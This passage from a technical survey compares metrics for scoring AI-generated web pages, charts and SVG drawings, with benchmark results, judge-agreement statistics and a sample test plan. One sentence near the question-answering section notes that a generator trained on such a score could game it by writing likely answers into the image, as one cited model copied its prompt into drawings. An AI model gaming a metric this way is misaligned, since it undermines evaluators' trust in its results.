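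Rendered pictures also share features such as flat colours and plain backgrounds, which raises all the scores. Suppose two drawings have the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), where the first number reflects only that both are flat drawings. Their cosine is 0.98. Subtracting the average vector, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1.

Zini and colleagues, who found that LPIPS hardly correlated with human ratings of single drawings, use a similar correction in their own metric, SVGauge. They apply principal component analysis and whitening to SigLIP vectors, which removes the average and rescales what remains so that no common feature dominates. SVGauge also has a model caption the drawing and compares the caption with the original prompt. It agreed with the ratings better than the other metrics they tested. The caption check suits drawings made from a description, but not screenshot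 copying, where there is no such prompt to compare with.

Embeddings can rank models well when the models differ a lot. *FullFront* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had ten models write web pages, then compared how several measures ranked the models with how people ranked them. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Measure | Average of four tasks | Page from a screenshot | Page from a description |
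|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Code comparison | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| CLIP | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

For pages copied from a screenshot, the four measures are practically tied. But these rankings are based on averages, and some of the models were very weak. On the individual pages that Wan and colleagues tested, CLIP agreed with people much less.

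Embedding similarity also drops only modestly when a page is seriously damaged. Sun and colleagues removed containers, changed text or left out styles in the code of 50 pages. The average similarity to the original was still 0.85 with CLIP and 0.76 with DINOv2.

CLIP score disagreed with people most clearly in Huang and colleagues' vote on copies of web pages. The system DCGen got only 2.6% of the votes but had the second-highest CLIP score with each of the three language models they tried. They explain that DCGen captured the content but distorted icons and misaligned elements, which people penalised heavily. The vote may exaggerate the gap, because people chose only the best of four copies, so a system that often came a close second would also get few votes.

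### Matching the elements on a page

Si and colleagues' Design2Code benchmark finds the blocks of text on both pages and pairs them up by how similar their text is. It then scores the pairs on separate aspects. If $M$ is the set of matched pairs and $S$ the area of a block, the block-match score is

$$\frac{\sum_{(p,q)\in M}(S_p+S_q)}{\sum_{(p,q)\in M}(S_p+S_q) + S_{\text{unmatched}}},$$

where $S_{\text{unmatched}}$ is the total area of blocks without a partner on either page. Missing and invented text therefore both lower it. The position score of a pair is

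$$1 - \max\left(|x_p - x_q|,\ |y_p - y_q|\right),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the centres of the blocks as fractions of the page's width and height. A third score measures how many characters the two blocks share, and a fourth uses a standard formula for how different two colours look.

If an extra line in a heading pushes a paragraph 24 pixels down a 2,000-pixel-tall page, the paragraph is still matched with its counterpart, and it scores 1 for text, 1 for colour and 0.988 for position. SSIM would instead compare lines of text with the gaps between them.

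A developer can also see what went wrong from the separate scores, but not from their average. The position, colour and block scores cover what mattered most to the people in Si and colleagues' study. The text score needs more care. If it counts shared characters without regard to order, "$19" and "$91" match perfectly. Repeated labels such as "Read more" can also be paired wrongly, and a photograph has no text to match.

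Huang and colleagues used the same kinds of scores on 50 pages. The last column shows the votes for best copy, also on 50 pages, though not necessarily the same ones.

| System | Block | Text | Position | Colour | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOne | 0.309 | 0.669 | 0.572 | 0.461 | 58.6% |
| CoT2C | 0.299 | 0.616 | 0.545 | 0.031 | 23.3% |
| S2C | 0.294 | 0.623 | 0.561 | 0.051 | 15.5% |
| DCGen | 0.323 | 0.645 | 0.557 | 0.061 | 2.6% |

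DOne has the highest text, position and colour scores, and people also ranked it first. DCGen has the highest block score and is not last on any of the four scores. Huang and colleagues attribute its block score to generic placeholders in the right places, which count as matches even though they look wrong. The colour scores of the other three systems are suspiciously low. They would mean that hardly any matched element had roughly the right colour, although dark text on a light background should be easy to copy.

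### Letting content move

Earth mover's distance treats one image as piles of earth and measures the work needed to rearrange them into the other image. The classic version uses only the pixels' brightness, so shuffling the pixels doesn't change the distance. Roberts and colleagues added the pixels' positions, so that moving content increases the distance, but less than losing it does.

Comparing every pixel with every other would take about 4.3 trillion comparisons for one screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels. They therefore cut each image into an 8-by-8 grid, which needs only 4,096 comparisons of patches. The cost of turning patch $t$ of one image into patch $u$ of the other is

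$$C[t,u] = \text{EMD}(P_t, P_u) + \text{distance}(t,u),$$

where the first term is the earth mover's distance between the patches' contents and the second is how far apart they are on the page. The program then finds the cheapest way to match up all the patches.

Suppose a photograph should fill one patch, but the model puts it in the next patch, which should be blank. The penalty is 5 for converting a photograph into a blank patch or the reverse, and 1 for moving a patch by one place. Converting both patches in place gives a total penalty of 10, while swapping them gives 2. If the photograph is six places away, swapping gives 12, so the program converts the patches instead. The penalty therefore grows with distance up to a limit of 10.

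To get a similarity, Roberts and colleagues divide by the distance from the reference $x$ to a plain black or white image, whichever is larger:

$$\text{EMS}(x,\hat{x}) = 1 - \frac{\text{EMD}(x,\hat{x})}{\max\{\text{EMD}(x,\text{black}),\ \text{EMD}(x,\text{white})\}} .$$

This normalization gives an empty white page a high score for most diagrams, because it divides by the distance to a black image and most diagrams are mostly white. If a diagram is at a distance of 90 from a black image and 10 from a white one, an empty white page scores $1 - 10/90$, or 0.89. Dividing by the smaller of the two distances would give it 0.

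Roberts and colleagues checked the patch version of earth mover's distance against source code, so there is little evidence on how well it agrees with human judgment. A different form of the measure did much better than SSIM in the web-page test by Wan and colleagues. Tolerating movement doesn't help a measure catch small errors that change the meaning, such as the reversed inequality, which barely lowered the patch version's score.

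### Questions answered from the picture alone

Another approach tests whether someone who sees only the copy can answer questions about the original. Lin and colleagues had models redraw 464 images, mostly photographs and illustrations, as SVG code. GPT-4o-mini then used each rendered drawing to answer a question about the original image. The questions came from three existing tests, MM-Vet (everyday scenes and text), MMMU (college subjects) and CV-Bench (counting, depth and spatial relations). The table shows the scores out of 100. VCoder is the team's own system, which gives Claude 4 Opus tools for detecting objects, outlines and text and lets it revise its drawing.

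| Picture | SigLIP similarity | MM-Vet | MMMU | CV-Bench | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 100 | 67.1 | 50.0 | 70.3 | 61.7 |
| VCoder | 71.0 | 54.2 | 48.6 | 61.3 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5 | 72.3 | 43.9 | 42.5 | 59.2 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 35.0 | 44.5 | 39.6 | 39.0 |
| OmniSVG | 46.2 | 9.4 | 43.8 | 32.4 | 25.2 |

GPT-5's drawings were slightly more similar to the originals by SigLIP, but VCoder's supported more correct answers. The difference between the two measures was sharper in an experiment with VCoder's tools. With tools that supplied only the objects' names and locations, SigLIP similarity was 70.8 and the MM-Vet score was 39.7. With all the tools, similarity rose only to 71.6, while the MM-Vet score rose to 54.1.

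The questions have to depend on the picture. OmniSVG, a specialised SVG model, scored 9.4 on MM-Vet but 43.8 on MMMU, where it beat GPT-5. Its drawings can't have been that informative, so GPT-4o-mini probably answered many MMMU questions from the wording, general knowledge or luck. A benchmark should measure how many questions the answering model gets right with a blank image. If the blank image scored 42 and the original 50, a drawing that scored 44 would have recovered a quarter of the difference.

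People scored 50.4 on questions about the original images and 40.6 on questions about the SVG drawings. The models that Lin and colleagues tested in place of people also did worse on the drawings. This suggests that the drawings lost information, but it doesn't show that people would rank different drawings in the same order as the question scores.

For a web page or chart, someone can write questions about the facts that matter, such as "What does the blue jacket cost?" or "In which month were sales lowest?", and score the image by how many a model answers correctly from it. The score drops if the jacket's price is wrong but not if the font changes. But it covers only the facts in the questions, and the model may misread a correct image. An image generator trained on this score could also write likely answers into the image, much as Rodriguez and colleagues' model copied its prompt into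 its drawings.

### Checking text and code

Text-recognition software can check the words in an image directly. It showed that Imagen 4 had failed to preserve chart labels, an error that SSIM had missed. The software's misreadings can look like errors in the generated image, so it should read the reference image too. For web pages, a program can instead take the text from the HTML, which avoids misreadings but may include text that the page never shows. Using both methods catches problems such as a price that is in the HTML but hidden behind a picture.

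If the reference comes with its source code, a program can also compare the source code of the two pages. Sun and colleagues use a weighted sum: 25% for the order of the HTML tags, 20% for the words, 10% for text style, 20% for images and 25% for form elements such as buttons and input boxes. The tag score is the length of the longest sequence of tags that appears in the same order in both pages, divided by the number of tags in the reference.

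The formula can give code a low score even when it renders identically to the reference. Suppose the reference builds a menu of three links as a list, with the tags nav, ul, li, a, li, a, li, a. The model writes nav, a, a, a and uses styles to make it look the same. The two sequences share four tags in order, so the menu scores only 4/8, or 0.5. The formula can also miss additions, because every part of it counts only what the reference contains. Inserting an advertisement, for example, may not lower the score at all.

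To see how much this matters, Sun and colleagues rewrote the code of 50 pages with different layout techniques, aiming to keep the appearance the same. The rewritten pages scored 0.952 on average and the deliberately damaged ones 0.727, so the score separates valid alternatives from broken pages. But the rewritten pages still lost 0.048, which is as large as the gap between many neighbouring models. Some of that penalty may be deserved, because the rewriting must have changed how some pages looked. Identical screenshots have an embedding similarity of exactly 1, but the rewritten pages averaged 0.969 with CLIP and 0.942 with DINOv2.

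The coding style of the reference pages can also favour one model. In FullFront, GPT-4o wrote a first version of each reference page from a real screenshot, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refined it. As a check, Sun and colleagues had Grok 4 build another set of pages. The table shows the results for a task in which models improve a rough page to match a screenshot.

| Who wrote the reference code | Code score, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Code score, GPT-5 | People's rating, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | People's rating, GPT-5 |
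|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.58 | 8.00 | 8.38 |
| Grok 4 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 8.30 | 8.52 |

People rated GPT-5 slightly higher on both sets, but Claude got the higher code score when it had refined the references. This is consistent with bias but doesn't prove it, because the pages in the two sets differ.

For charts, it helps to compare what the code does instead of how it reads. One script might draw twelve monthly bars with a single plotting command and a list of twelve numbers, while another might use a loop that issues twelve commands. Chen and colleagues compare syntax trees (diagrams of a program's grammatical structure) as part of their test of scientific figures, and these two scripts would have quite different trees. Their recorded plotting calls would differ too, with one call in the first script and twelve in the second. A program can avoid this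 problem by inspecting the finished charts, which both contain twelve rectangles with heights in data units. A bar that is 5% too tall then counts as a clear error, although it hardly affects SSIM. Such inspection works for plotting libraries that keep these objects, but not for a TikZ drawing with coordinates typed in by hand.

SVG drawings are in between, because the code lists shapes but not what they stand for. *SVGenius* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) bases 60% of its path-structure score on how much the shapes in the two images overlap, and 40% on the code. For the code part, a program centres and rescales the drawings, then pairs up their paths by outline, colour and location. It also compares the number of paths and their order, because later shapes cover earlier ones. A circle drawn as two half-circles therefore loses points even if it looks perfect.

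The best models score very low on this measure when they draw from a description. On easy drawings, GPT-4o scored 0.197 out of 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.167, although Claude did better on two CLIP-based measures and on a model of human preferences. Many good drawings can fit the same description, and few of them will have the same paths as the reference, so the score is better suited to tasks where the model copies an image.

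### How well model judges agree with people

Sun and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare each copy with its reference and rate ten aspects from 0 to 10, including alignment, colour and text accuracy. *LongWebBench* uses GPT-4o to rate five aspects for long web pages.

The published correlations between judges and people look alike but measure different things:

| Test | What the correlation compares | Agreement |
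|---|---|---|
| FullFront, main set | rankings of 10 models | 0.94, average of four tasks |
| FullFront, pages built by Grok 4 | rankings of 6 models | 0.89, 0.94 and 0.83 on three tasks |
| FullFront, four different judges | scores of single outputs | 0.36 to 0.81 |
| LongWebBench | scores of 100 single pages | 0.83 (Pearson), 0.87 (rank) |

With six models, a rank correlation of 0.94 means that the judge and people disagree only about the order of two neighbours. LongWebBench's 0.83 is much harder to reach than FullFront's, because the errors on single pages don't average out. The three people who rated its pages correlated with one another at about 0.81 on average. If their errors were independent, a fourth person's scores would correlate with the average of the three at about

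$$\frac{0.81\sqrt{3}}{\sqrt{1 + 2 \times 0.81}} = 0.87,$$

so the judge is nearly as good as one more person. It did best on the length of the page (0.92) and worst on visual style (0.60). The style score is 80% the judge's rating and 20% DINO similarity, a mixture chosen because it agreed best with people.

High agreement over all models can hide poor agreement among the best ones. In FullFront's task of copying a screenshot, people rated GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash highest, in that order. The judge's order was Claude, GPT-4.1, Gemini, GPT-5, and the rank correlation between the two orders is 0. People's averages for the four ranged only from 8.40 to 8.88, so their order is also uncertain. Newer models score even closer to the top of the scale, with 9.56 for GPT-5.5 and 9.31 for Claude Opus 4.8.

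The choice of judge matters a lot for single pages. Sun and colleagues ran four judges three times each on the same 200 samples. The last column shows the gap between the average scores of the best and worst of six models. In people's ratings, that gap was 3.0 points.

| Judge | Rank correlation with people | Correlation between repeat runs | Gap between best and worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.81 | 0.88 | 2.7 |
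| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.97 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.76 | 0.97 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 1.0 |

All four judges ranked the six models in the same order as people did, though for Grok 4 this was partly luck. Its scores for the same output varied by about 1.1 points between runs, while its averages for the top three models were only 0.05 apart. Even with 200 outputs per model, that much variation between runs would reverse a gap of 0.05 about a third of the time.

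Grok 4's scores are unstable, but even averaging a very large number of its runs would raise its correlation with people's scores only to about $0.36/\sqrt{0.41}$, or 0.56, still well below what the other judges reach in a single run. A more stable judge isn't necessarily more accurate, since Claude's scores varied more than Gemini's but agreed slightly better with people's.

Judges might also favour models from their own company. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated its own pages 0.38 points higher than people did, but it overrated pages by GPT-5 (0.37) and Claude (0.39) by about as much. Claude was about equally strict with all three. This is good evidence against self-preference in these two judges. Gemini rated the weakest model 0.15 points lower than people did, so it exaggerates the difference between good and bad pages. Sun and colleagues describe its overrating as a constant shift, which their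 figures don't support. Grok 4 understated that difference by rating the weakest model 2.5 points too high.

Judges that compare two copies directly avoid the problem of scale but can still be wrong. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between each system and S2C, the simplest one. When DCGen and S2C both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o picked DCGen about 66% of the time, although people voted S2C the best copy six times as often as DCGen. Such a judge may also favour whichever picture comes first, so careful testers show it each pair in both orders and count a changed answer as a tie.

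Agreement between two model judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because both judges can make the same mistakes. In LongWebBench, the average scores that GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash gave four models had a correlation of 0.992, but both judges could still miss a wrong price.

The cost depends mainly on the number of calls to the judge. Rating 200 pages from four models takes 800 calls, or 2,400 with three runs each. Comparing every pair of the four models in both orders also takes 2,400. The tournament that Yang and colleagues used for training compares 16 attempts at each screenshot, or 120 pairs. SSIM and element matching need no judge calls, so they are more practical for checking every version of a model during development.

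### A plan for a screenshot-to-HTML test

Suppose a team wants to know which of two models, A and B, is better at turning screenshots into web pages. It has 200 reference pages with their HTML and image files. Instead of combining everything into one score, it can assign each question to the measure that suits it:

| Question | Measure | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code produce a page? | Render success rate | Count a failure as a loss in every comparison |
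| Are all elements there, with the right words? | Block match and text match | Require prices, dates and other numbers to match exactly |
| Is everything in the right place? | Position of matched elements | Render the reference HTML again and confirm that it scores 1 |
| Do colours and pictures match? | Colour of matched elements, and LPIPS on each picture cut out of both pages | Look at the pictures with the worst scores |
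| Does the page convey the same facts? | Five questions per page, answered from the screenshot | Report the scores of the original and of a blank page |
| Do the buttons work? | A script that clicks them and checks the result | Have a person repeat some of the clicks |
| Which copy looks closer overall? | A model judge that sees each pair in both orders | Compare its choices with people's |

LPIPS is useful here because cropping out each picture and comparing it separately removes the shifts in position that distort its scores on whole pages. For testing the buttons, a fixed script is safer than an AI agent when the expected result is simple. In *LongWebBench*, one agent carries out each step and another checks it, and the checker's verdicts matched human verdicts on 89% of 455 steps. If errors at that rate were independent, all the verdicts on a five-step task would be right only 57% of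 the time.

The team then picks 100 of the 200 pages at random, shows five people the reference and both copies without naming the models, and records the majority's choice for each page. If the judge agrees with the majority on 80 of the 100 pages, the 95% margin of error on that 80% is about 8 percentage points. The team can also show people some pages on which the measures disagree, to find out why, but it should leave those pages out of the agreement figure because they are unusually hard.

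The overall agreement isn't enough to decide whether to trust the judge. Here are two invented results for the 100 pages, with ties left out:

| | Pages on which people prefer A | Judge picks A on these | Pages on which people prefer B | Judge picks A on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 64 | 51 | 36 | 7 |
| Second result | 42 | 40 | 58 | 18 |

In both cases the judge picks A on 58 pages and agrees with people on 80. In the first, its error rate is about the same in both directions, and people also prefer A overall. In the second, it picks A on almost all the pages where people do, but also on nearly a third of the pages where people pick B, and people prefer B overall. The team should therefore count the judge's mistakes separately for each model. If the counts resemble the second case, the team should compare A and B using only people's choices until it finds out why the judge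 favors A's pages.
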